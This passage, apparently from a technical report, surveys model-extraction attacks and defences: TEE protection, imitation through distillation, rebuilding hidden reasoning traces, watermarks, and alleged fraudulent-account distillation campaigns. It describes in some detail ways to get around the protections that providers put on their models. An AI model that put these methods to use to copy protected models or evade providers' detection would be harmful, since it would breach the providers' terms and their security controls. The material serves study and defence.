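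On a desktop computer, a ResNet-18 classified about 8 pictures a second with the whole network in the TEE, 47 to 65 with TEESlice, and 289 with no protection. Across three types of network, TEESlice was 6 to 47 times faster than putting the whole network in the TEE, but 1.4 to 12 times slower than using no protection. Accuracy stayed about the same in most tests and fell by about three percentage points in the worst. The developer has to train the model for TEESlice from the start, so TEESlice can't protect an existing model as it stands.

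Even a perfect TEE doesn't stop the user from training a copy on the model's answers. The low accuracies in the last two rows of the table partly reflect the small query budget, which was under 500 pictures for the animals and vehicles. A phone owner has no such limit. At the speeds measured on the desktop, labelling 100,000 pictures would take about 26 minutes with TEESlice, or less than four hours with the whole network in the TEE, and would cost only electricity. Atli and colleagues' label-only copies were poor for birds but good for traffic signs, so the remaining risk depends heavily on the task.

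The TEE could count queries and stop answering at a limit. But an app that tracks a face at 30 frames a second makes 108,000 queries in an hour of normal use, so any limit low enough to hinder extraction would also make the app useless.

### Attacks and designs since TEESlice

Masks work only if the TEE uses each one once. If the TEE adds 62 to a hidden 7 and later to a hidden 9, the GPU receives 69 and 71, and the user learns that the second value is 2 higher. Preparing fresh masks takes time, so some language model designs prepare their noise in advance. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack that defeats such designs by combining information from several queries.

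Disguised weights have also been vulnerable. The mobile *SoK* describes ArrowMatch, which recovers a language model's private weights by comparing the disguised weights with a public model's. The same researchers proposed a stronger disguise that makes the model take 46 per cent longer to run.

*TensorShield* (2025) returns to protecting selected parts of a trained network, but chooses them by analysing which matter most to its decisions. The mobile *SoK* reports that *TensorShield* runs up to 25 times faster than earlier TEE designs and protects the model almost as well as a TEE that holds all of it. That protection depends on choosing the right parts, which Zhang and colleagues found difficult in their tests. *Amulet* (2025) also warns that the unprotected part of a divided model still contains some of what the model learned.

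Improvements in hardware and software may make it unnecessary to divide the network. *TZ-LLM* (2025) protects an entire language model with TrustZone and lets it use the phone's AI chip. The mobile *SoK* reports that this delays the first token by 5.2 to 28.3 per cent and slows later tokens by 1.3 to 4.9 per cent, compared with running the model unprotected. These slowdowns are far smaller than the fiftyfold one that led designers to divide networks. But phones still lack a widely used system that lets ordinary developers run their models in a TEE. TEEs can also leak information through side channels, which Zhang and colleagues excluded from their tests.

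### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model on many devices without collecting their data in one place. In each round, a server sends the current parameters to the participating devices. They train the model on their own data and send back the changes, which the server averages to produce the next version.

In standard federated learning, the protocol gives participants the model's parameters, so someone who follows every rule ends up with an exact copy of the current version. Zhao and colleagues list federated learning among the systems vulnerable to model extraction, but in this form a participant doesn't need to extract the model. The owner can restrict only what participants do with the model afterwards, through a contract and perhaps a watermark to help identify copies. This may be enough for a dozen named hospitals, but a contract would be very hard to enforce against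 a million phone owners.

### Consumer phones and managed devices

The developer of a valuable model for consumer phones should assume that some users are malicious. A phone's owner can analyse the app in private for as long as they like, with little risk of discovery, and may obtain the exact model. Only one user has to succeed, because that person can share the file with everyone else. A developer who assumes some users are malicious won't rely on encryption that the phone must undo where its owner can observe it, though the assumption alone doesn't make the model safe.

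The assumption is less necessary on managed devices, such as tablets that a hospital provides to its staff. The hospital's administrator chooses the software and can stop staff from installing tools that read an app's memory. The developer can also require remote attestation before releasing the model. A nurse who wanted the parameters would have to break the tablet's restrictions and risk their job, so it is reasonable to treat the nurse as honest-but-curious. The administrator has more control over the tablet, so the developer depends on its contract with the hospital to keep the administrator from extracting the model.

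Managing the tablets that run a model protects it only if the developer doesn't also ship the model to consumers. Sun and colleagues found the same encrypted model, which checks that a camera is seeing a live person, in 81 apps. A thief could take such a model from whichever app protected it least.

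## Training on a language model's answers as an ordinary customer

A paying customer can copy a language model by training another model on thousands of its answers, even if the provider keeps the parameters on its own servers. Each answer is an example of how to respond to a prompt.

### Alpaca

Developers usually pre-train a language model on a huge collection of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then teach it to follow instructions in a much shorter stage called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning requires thousands of instructions with good answers, which are expensive for people to write. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) had one of OpenAI's models write them instead.

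The Stanford researchers started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They gave examples from this set to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and prompted it to write more like them. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a pre-trained model from Meta with seven billion parameters, which took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

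Five of the researchers compared answers from Alpaca and OpenAI's model without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. The judges had built Alpaca and the test was small, as they acknowledged. Alpaca also made factual mistakes, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

Taori and colleagues allowed only academic use of Alpaca, for three reasons. Meta's licence for LLaMA ruled out commercial use, OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from developing models that compete with OpenAI, and the researchers considered Alpaca's safety measures inadequate for general use.

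### Style without knowledge

Several groups soon announced similar models, and some claimed to have nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by building their own copies. They didn't need the API for most of their data, because people had already posted many ChatGPT conversations online. They collected about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research data set, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on this mixture.

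About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, again without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 per cent of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

On standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the copies did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. The table shows the percentage of factual questions that LLaMA models of two sizes answered correctly. ChatGPT answered 31 per cent of them correctly.

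| Training data from ChatGPT | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| The broad mixture of conversations | 10% | 15% |
| About 6,000 factual questions and answers | 22% | 27% |

The copies had learned mainly ChatGPT's style from the conversations. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA also used a list 13 per cent of the time before training and 81 per cent of the time after training on the largest data set. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83 per cent of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. Crowd workers without expert knowledge or much time could easily mistake a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one.

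Gudibande and colleagues attributed this to pre-training. Their imitation data amounted to perhaps a thousandth of the text used to pre-train a model, too little to add much knowledge. Starting from a larger model helped far more than adding conversations. They concluded that a company with a much stronger pre-trained model was at little risk from imitation. A company that had only fine-tuned a public model on private data was more exposed, since a competitor could start from the same public model.

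In the last row of the table, the larger copy closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT with only 6,000 examples of the right kind. This is less reassuring for providers, because a customer who wants one particular ability can copy much of it cheaply. Gudibande and colleagues also noted that they had tried only simple methods, and that reinforcement learning might give better results.

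### What reasoning traces added

A reasoning trace sets out the steps that lead to a conclusion, whereas ChatGPT's answers in 2023 often showed few of them. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured how much these steps help a student model. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on responses to 10,000 questions from R1, a DeepSeek reasoning model that shows users its traces. Llama's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems was 42.1 per cent before training, 44.0 per cent after training on R1's answers alone, and 59.6 per cent after training on both the answers and the traces.

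A customer who trains a serious competitor is unlikely to stop at distillation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problems many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with distillation on the same mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning alone usually beat distillation alone, but distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. The combined test covered only models with at most three billion parameters because computing power was limited.

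The order matters because reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so a student learns nothing from a problem it never solves. A student that solves a hard problem in 5 per cent of its attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation did more than reinforcement learning to increase the number of problems a student could solve given many attempts. Reinforcement learning then made the student more likely to solve them the first time.

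These results partly change the 2023 conclusion. In mathematics and similar reasoning, a modest number of responses can now improve a student's ability as well as its style. But the training questions in these experiments were similar to the test questions, as in the successful 2023 test with factual questions. On a set of coding problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 13.1 to 9.8 per cent after training on R1's traces. The experiments did not test general factual knowledge, which the 2023 copies had failed to acquire. The newer students also started from better pre-trained models, and Gudibande and colleagues had identified weak pre-trained models as the main obstacle.

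### Rebuilding a hidden trace

Many commercial providers now hide the model's full reasoning trace and return a short summary with the final answer. Zhang and colleagues showed that a customer can train a separate model to fill in the missing steps.

Suppose the question is how much six $10 tickets cost with a 10 per cent discount. The answer is $54, and the summary describes multiplying and then subtracting the discount. The rebuilding model might write: "Six tickets cost 6 × 10 = 60. Ten per cent of 60 is 6, so the total is 60 − 6 = 54." The target's reasoning may have been different, but the rebuilt version is still a useful example for training a student model.

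To train the rebuilding model, the customer needs examples of complete traces, which can come from a weaker model that shows its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues collected traces for 10,000 questions from such a helper model. They had another model summarise each trace in the style of the target's summaries. They then trained the rebuilding model to maximise the average of

log p(t | x, y, b),

where x is the question, y the answer, b the summary and t the helper's full trace. In other words, the model learned to make the real trace as probable as possible given the other three.

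Next, they sent 10,000 different questions to GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model, for $173.28. The rebuilding model turned each answer and summary into a full trace, and the researchers trained two students on the results, Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The helper was either R1, which is about as good at mathematics as GPT-5.4 mini, or a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters.

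The table shows the students' accuracy on the competition mathematics problems and on science and mathematics problems from India's engineering entrance exam.

| What the student trained on | Qwen, competition | Llama, competition | Qwen, exam | Llama, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| The target's answers | 68.4% | 13.0% | 27.6% | 6.3% |
| The target's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
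| The weak helper's own traces | 63.2% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 11.3% |
| Traces rebuilt with the weak helper | 73.2% | 48.3% | 31.6% | 16.8% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |
| Traces rebuilt with R1 as helper | 76.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 19.9% |

Training directly on the answers and summaries that GPT-5.4 mini returned made both student models worse, so hiding the reasoning trace stops the simplest attack. Training on rebuilt traces worked far better. With R1 as the helper, Llama reached 52.4 per cent on the competition problems, compared with 16.4 per cent when it trained on the answers and summaries.

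Most of that gain probably came from R1 rather than from GPT-5.4 mini. A customer with access to R1 could train Llama directly on R1's traces and reach 59.6 per cent without querying OpenAI. Only Qwen did better with the rebuilt traces, and only on the competition problems.

The results with the weak helper better show what the customer gains from the target. Qwen scored 10 points higher on the competition problems and about 12 points higher on the exam than when it was trained on the helper's own traces. But those traces had made Qwen worse, so its gains over having no further training were only 2.0 and 3.3 points. Both students did worse on the coding problems than before training. The attack works, but with a weak helper and 10,000 queries it didn't produce a model close to GPT-5.4 mini, which scores 91.4 per cent on the competition problems.

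More queries would probably help the attacker. With R1 as the helper, Qwen's accuracy on the competition problems rose from 67.0 per cent with 5,000 queries to 80.8 per cent with 15,000. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt traces without summaries, again with R1, Qwen scored 71.8 per cent on the competition problems and 41.6 per cent on the exam, so withholding summaries would weaken the attack but not stop it.

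Javaheri and colleagues used a simpler version, in which a small model expands the summaries without special training. They report that, after reinforcement learning, students trained on these expansions improved about as much as students trained on full traces. They applied the attack to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and told all three companies before publishing.

The provider could make rebuilding harder by leaving steps out of the answer itself, but honest customers often need those steps, as a mathematician does when asking for a proof.

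Another attack recovers the hidden trace word for word. Some services return the trace in encrypted form along with the answer. According to Javaheri and colleagues, a user can send this encrypted text to a cheaper model from the same family, which outputs the trace in plain text. Getting around the encryption breaks the protocol rules, as it does with an encrypted model on a phone. A provider can fix this flaw, but it can't prevent customers from guessing the steps behind an answer.

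### Answers that teach badly

A provider can instead show the trace but choose its words so that a student model learns less from it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed doing this one token at a time. In their method, the target model still favours tokens to which it assigns high probability, but among those it gives more weight to the ones that would make a student perform worse.

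The provider doesn't know which student a customer will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. It then makes a second version of the proxy by shifting the parameters a small step ε in the direction that makes it worse at, say, mathematics. For each possible next token, the provider calculates

Δ = (log q′ − log q) / ε,

where q is the token's probability under the original proxy and q′ is its probability under the worse one. A positive Δ means that the worse proxy likes the token more. Training on that token would therefore push a student towards being worse at mathematics. The target chooses each token with a probability proportional to

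exp(log p / τ + λΔ),

where p is the target's own probability for the token, τ controls how random its choices are, and λ sets the strength of the defence.

Suppose the target is explaining a sum and the next word could be "plus", "and" or "minus", of which only "minus" is wrong. In the table, τ is 1.

| Next word | Original probability | λΔ | Probability with the defence | Probability with λ four times as large |
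|---|---|---|---|---|
| plus | 60% | −0.5 | 36% | 3% |
| and | 35% | +0.5 | 56% | 85% |
| minus | 5% | +0.5 | 8% | 12% |

The mild defence mostly replaces one correct word with another. The strong defence more than doubles the chance of a mistake, and a long trace has many places where a mistake can occur.

Savani and colleagues tested the defence on a target with seven billion parameters, using a proxy and a student from different model families. At one setting, the target still solved 70 per cent of the problems, while the student did worse than if it had never trained on the traces. Making the target's choices more random would alone have harmed the student that much only if the target's accuracy fell to 20 per cent. Libon and colleagues report a similar trade-off, with the target's accuracy falling by about 20 per cent and the student's by about 40 per cent.

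Customers pay for correct answers, and Javaheri and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent relative loss of accuracy probably too much for a real service. They trained students on traces from defended targets that had lost 10, 30 or 86 per cent of their accuracy. Reinforcement learning then repaired most of the damage in the first two groups, whose students did almost as well as students trained on undefended traces. In the third group the damage remained, mainly because the target had become a very poor teacher.

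Newer methods try to reduce the harm to customers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only the few parts of a trace that matter most to a student, and tries to make the changes hard to notice. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that the target's accuracy is not enough to measure that harm, because a trace can reach the right answer and still be too awkward to use. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) has a language model rewrite the whole trace. It reports that students trained on the rewritten traces fell to about 10 per cent on a difficult multiple-choice test, which is close to random guessing.

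### Marks that might pass to a student

A text watermark can mark every answer, unlike the trigger pictures used to watermark image classifiers, so a customer can't avoid it by choosing different prompts.

In one common design, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which quarter of the vocabulary is favoured at each step. The model adds 2 to the logits of the favoured tokens, which makes it more likely to write them. If all tokens were otherwise equally likely, favoured ones would make up 71 per cent of the text instead of 25 per cent. The effect on real text is smaller, because often only a few words make sense.

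Anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In a text of 200 tokens, chance alone would produce about 50. A count of 80 would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 texts. Taori and colleagues used a similar watermark on the output of their public Alpaca demonstration.

A student model that trains on watermarked text may pick up the same slight preference for certain tokens. The provider could then test a competitor's model by counting the favoured tokens in its output. Wang and Luan note that paraphrasing a text, or translating it into another language and back, can weaken the watermark. Neither requires the key, so a customer could rewrite the answers before training on them.

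### Testing the defences together

Researchers have usually tested these defences on different models and prompts, and each against only one or two attacks. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that compared six attacks and ten defences under the same conditions. About 80 per cent of the prompts in its main pool came from real users' conversations, and most tests used 1,000 queries.

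The comparison covered attacks on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and each copy started from one with eight billion. The table gives the copies' average accuracy on six standard tests and a score for how closely their answers to open-ended prompts resembled the target's, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Attack | Method | Accuracy | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Trains directly on the target's answers | 61.10% | 0.337 |
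| SODA | Also trains the copy to prefer the target's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| Model Leeching | Puts questions into templates and keeps only the answer text | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Generates its own questions, including follow-ups | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | Repeatedly compares the target's answers with the copy's | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| GAD | Trains the copy against a model that tries to tell its answers from the target's | 55.80% | 0.148 |

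The simplest attack, essentially the one the Alpaca researchers used, worked as well as any of the others. Model Leeching produced a model that matched its accuracy but bore very little resemblance to the target.

More queries made little difference to accuracy, with SeqKD scoring 60.70 per cent with 100 queries and 60.54 per cent with 10,000. The copies probably got most of their ability from pre-training, as Gudibande and colleagues' copies did in 2023. This also makes the defences hard to judge, because a defence can't remove ability that a copy didn't get from the target.

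To test the defences, Liu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters as the target and trained the copies from a Qwen model with seven billion. The next table shows the copies' accuracy with three defences meant to make answers less useful for training. DOGe, like antidistillation sampling, is designed to produce text that is correct but hard to learn from.

| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
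|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

The largest reduction in a copy's score was 3.5 points, and in two cases the score improved. Trace rewriting never lowered a copy's score by more than one point, although its inventors had reported student models performing no better than guessing. Both findings may be right, because most of the benchmark's prompts were general requests rather than reasoning problems. They suggest that a provider shouldn't expect the stronger result on ordinary traffic. Detectors that examine only the queries caught at most 5 per cent of SeqKD's batches of ordinary prompts.

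The watermarks gave even less protection. Liu and colleagues tested three ways of marking answers, including the favoured-token design, which they call Radioactivity. The table gives the p-values for Radioactivity, each being the probability that chance alone would produce a signal at least as strong as the one observed. A provider would want a very low p-value for students trained on marked answers and a high one for students trained on unmarked answers.

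| Attack | Student trained on unmarked answers | Student trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |

The SeqKD student showed almost no trace of the mark, and the SODA result went in the wrong direction. The QEDKS result is the most worrying, because the detector found overwhelming evidence against a student that had never been trained on a marked answer, so a provider that relied on this test could accuse an innocent competitor. The other two watermarks didn't give consistent evidence either. DuFFin, a method that compares models' answers to test questions, gave the three copies lower average scores than it gave four models that had not been extracted from the target.

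Liu and colleagues then rewrote the marked answers before training new SeqKD students on them. The table shows what happened with the favoured-token watermark.

| Training answers | p-value | Accuracy | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 0.901 | 58.29% | 0.374 |
| Marked | 0.309 | 58.05% | 0.377 |
| Marked, then paraphrased | 0.528 | 56.05% | 0.173 |
| Marked, then translated into French and back | 0.797 | 48.62% | 0.088 |

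Paraphrasing lowered the student's accuracy by only two points but removed more than half of its resemblance to the target. Translation did much more damage. In this test, though, a customer had no reason to do either, because the original mark was too weak to prove anything. Its p-value was 0.309, meaning that a result at least as strong would arise by chance almost one time in three.

The benchmark tested watermarks with only 1,000 answers. If a student trained on a million marked answers, the bias it learned from them might be easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues raise the open question of whether a watermark can survive when a customer rebuilds the traces with a separate model.

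### What the contract permits

Except for the user who gets around the encryption, the customers in these experiments sent ordinary prompts and trained models on the replies. Cryptographers would call them honest-but-curious. Whether they also followed the terms of use depends on the contract and on what they built.

The OpenAI terms that Taori and colleagues described in 2023 prohibited developing models that compete with OpenAI. A clause like this doesn't necessarily prohibit all training on the answers. A hospital that trains a small model to sort its own letters isn't obviously competing with OpenAI, but a start-up that trains a chatbot for sale clearly is. Providers may even sell distillation themselves. Savani and colleagues mention that OpenAI offered it as a service within its API, so some customers may pay to use a technique that would breach the contract if they used it to build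 a competing model.

A contract also binds only those who agree to it. Gudibande and colleagues gathered most of their training data from public websites without querying OpenAI. Taori and colleagues published their 52,000 examples, so anyone could train on them without opening an account.

| What someone does | Protocol rules | A term that forbids building competing models |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model for internal use on the answers | Keeps them | Probably keeps it |
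| Trains a competing chatbot on the answers | Keeps them | Breaks it |
| Uses the provider's own distillation service as intended | Keeps them | Keeps it |
| Trains a competing chatbot on conversations that other people posted | Sends no queries | May never have agreed to it |
| Gets around the encryption on hidden traces to train a competing chatbot | Breaks them | Breaks it |

The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson doubt that providers can enforce many of these restrictions, even when the breach is clear. They argue that copyright probably doesn't protect most of what a model writes, so the provider may have nothing to license. In the United States, federal copyright law can also override a contract that creates a similar right. They consider bans on competing models especially doubtful, because such bans restrict competition.

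The main counter-argument is that people can make binding promises about things that copyright doesn't protect. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced a licence against a man who had bought a telephone directory on disc and resold the listings, even though it assumed that copyright didn't cover them. But when the lyrics website Genius, whose terms barred commercial copying, sued Google for copying its transcriptions, another appeals court held in 2022 that copyright law overrode the contract claim. A provider's chances may therefore depend on which court hears the case.

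These doubts affect the legal risk a customer faces, but a start-up that trains a competing chatbot on the model's answers has still broken the terms it agreed to, whether or not a court would award damages.

The provider can close the account without going to court. To continue, the customer then has to sign up under another name, which also breaks the protocol rules.

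## Distillation through fraudulent accounts, 2024 to 2026

Since January 2025, American AI developers and the US government have accused several Chinese companies of distilling American language models, in many cases through thousands of false accounts. In most research on model extraction, researchers attack their own models or ask the provider's permission, whereas these companies allegedly broke the providers' rules on purpose. The accusers hold most of the evidence and have published only part of it.

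### The first accusations

The dispute became public in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. According to BGR's *OpenAI says it has evidence DeepSeek used ChatGPT to train its AI*, OpenAI and Microsoft investigated accounts in 2024 that they believed belonged to DeepSeek, and OpenAI blocked them. DeepSeek had not commented on the allegations at the time.

In February 2026, three American developers made further accusations. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its models, about twice the number of examples used to train Alpaca.

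Anthropic described much larger campaigns on 23 February. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Accused company | Exchanges | Abilities it allegedly wanted to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, handling politically sensitive questions |
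| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning over many steps, using tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using and coordinating tools |

MiniMax accounts for nearly 80 per cent of the total. Anthropic says it detected this campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

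DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges, but that figure may understate their value. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, so its model learns from Claude's judgement of the model's attempts as well as from text that Claude wrote.

### The US government's accusations

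The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that a White House memorandum of 23 April described deliberate, industrial-scale activity by foreign entities, mainly in China. In July, the US government accused Moonshot of covertly copying an Anthropic model to develop its Kimi K3 and of using Nvidia chips in violation of export controls, according to a summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026).

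On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI jointly published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory for American AI developers. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

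Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but it dates R1's release to early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August of that year. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions, but it can't have used it to train the original R1. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which Moonshot could have used without a false account because OpenAI published its parameters for download. The advisory also says that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, which may have broken Anthropic's rules but is not distillation.

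### The campaigns of summer 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One accusation in it goes beyond collecting training data. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Anthropic found that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. People who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi were therefore sometimes getting answers from Claude. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that one of these requests was linked to China's army and concerned analysing surveillance camera footage.

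OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract hidden reasoning traces, which OpenAI calls protected reasoning. The attempt began at a low volume on 1 July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI linked similar prompts to a cluster of more than 15,000 users and says it had fully disrupted it by 28 July.

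OpenAI didn't say how many of the 16,000 requests succeeded. It said the operators hadn't broken its encryption, compromised a database or gained direct access to stored conversations. They used the same interface as other customers, so this was extraction rather than the theft of stored files. Independent researchers had also found weaknesses in how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google protected hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers' attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the findings.

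### Which rules these users break

A customer who, under its own name, trains a competing model on Claude's answers may break its contract while following every protocol rule. The accused companies don't have that option because Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. They have to get around this restriction before they can send any prompts.

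| What the companies allegedly do | What it gets around | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| Buy access from unofficial resellers, which the advisory calls "transfer stations" | Regional bans | Access to the model |
| Open accounts under false identities | Account closures | A new account whenever the provider closes one |
| Spread requests over many accounts and cloud services | Usage limits and monitoring | A high volume without conspicuous accounts |
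| Share premium subscriptions among teams of developers | Conditions on who may use a subscription | Cheaper answers |
| Extract hidden reasoning | The provider's protections for it | Better training data |

These users have much more to gain from breaking the rules than the attackers of 2016, who could copy a model from a single account for a few cents. The providers' restrictions are part of the reason, since a company that badly needs data but has no lawful access can get the data only by deceiving the provider.

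This deception is easy to miss in a single account. Most of the prompts are well formed and the system accepts them, so a cryptographer who saw only those messages might call the user honest-but-curious. The behaviour is clearly malicious only when one considers who opened the accounts and how they work together.

The published figures suggest that each account needs to send few requests. Anthropic's February totals average just under 700 exchanges per account. The requests that Moonshot allegedly relayed average about 56 per account over ten days, or fewer than six a day. OpenAI's July figures come to at most four requests per user over two days. A detector like PRADA needs over 100 queries from an account, so it would never have tested a user who sent four.

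### Looking for networks instead of prompts

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete, transparent reasoning. Any analyst might send this prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Repetition alone is weak evidence of extraction, because an honest company that has built Claude into its invoicing software also sends the same template thousands of times a day. That company can use one account under its own name. An extractor has to make the same volume look like the work of many unrelated customers, which can leave evidence in the accounts.

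Suppose 500 new accounts each send 30 requests a day, so no single account stands out. If the provider notices that 400 of them share a few payment cards and tend to start and stop at the same minute, it can pool their records and examine 12,000 requests a day as if they came from one customer. Anthropic says it found shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing in the DeepSeek campaign.

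Detectors that analyse only the queries are still limited when they pool queries across accounts. If Moonshot forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, even 300,000 of them might look like normal traffic, because they came from real people. The provider would have to rely on payment records, network addresses and timing instead. An extractor can disguise these too, for example by using separate cards or mixing several kinds of account. Anthropic says that Moonshot's varied accounts made its campaign harder to recognise as coordinated.

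Resellers complicate detection further. Anthropic describes one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The reseller replaces each account the provider closes, so closing accounts one at a time achieves little.

Both companies therefore act against whole networks. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acted against between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands, in some cases less than two hours after an operation began, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. These are counts of accounts rather than people or companies, and a rise may come from more extraction, better detection or faster replacement of closed accounts.

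### What the responses cost other customers

The joint advisory recommends watching for accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large business. These signs fit a distillation campaign, but also a start-up that moves a successful product from another provider and needs its full allowance on the first day. A provider would do less harm by asking questions before closing the account.

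Stricter identity checks make false accounts harder to create. Anthropic has strengthened its checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says extractors exploited most often. Students and small companies may have few documents to offer, so the checks will be hardest to pass for some of the customers these programmes were meant to help. OpenAI now requires intermediaries to get approval before they give third parties direct access to its models, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). Companies that only build a model into their own app are exempt.

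The advisory also recommends that providers, cloud companies and resellers compare what they know. If a network spreads its requests over three services, each might notice only a little activity, but their combined records could show how large the network is. However, if one provider wrongly flags an honest customer's payment card or network address, that customer could lose access to every participating service. Sharing technical indicators is less intrusive than sharing prompts, although network addresses and payment details can still identify people.

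The agencies' most troubling recommendation is for providers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. An honest customer who is wrongly suspected can complain about a refusal or go elsewhere, but may use a quietly degraded answer in a medical summary or a piece of software without knowing that anything is wrong. The benefit is also uncertain, because the advisory says that the accused companies check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures, and in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, defences that altered answers reduced a copy's accuracy by at most 3.5 points.

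Anthropic has concentrated on blocking requests for hidden reasoning. It says that its classifiers wrongly flag less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. At that rate, an honest developer who sends 100,000 requests a day could lose nearly 100 of them. Some developers probably lose more than others, because an app that teaches mathematics and asks for every step looks more like an extractor than one that translates menus. KultureGeek reports that since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, to make repeated attempts expensive, so developers may have to pay for requests that were wrongly blocked.

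OpenAI's newer protections, in the GPT-6.2 models released in November, tie hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone changes an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that came after it. This affects many honest developers, who shorten old messages to save money. According to 日本時事新聞, the model may then have to redo its reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends adding to conversations without rewriting them, or using its own tool to shorten them.

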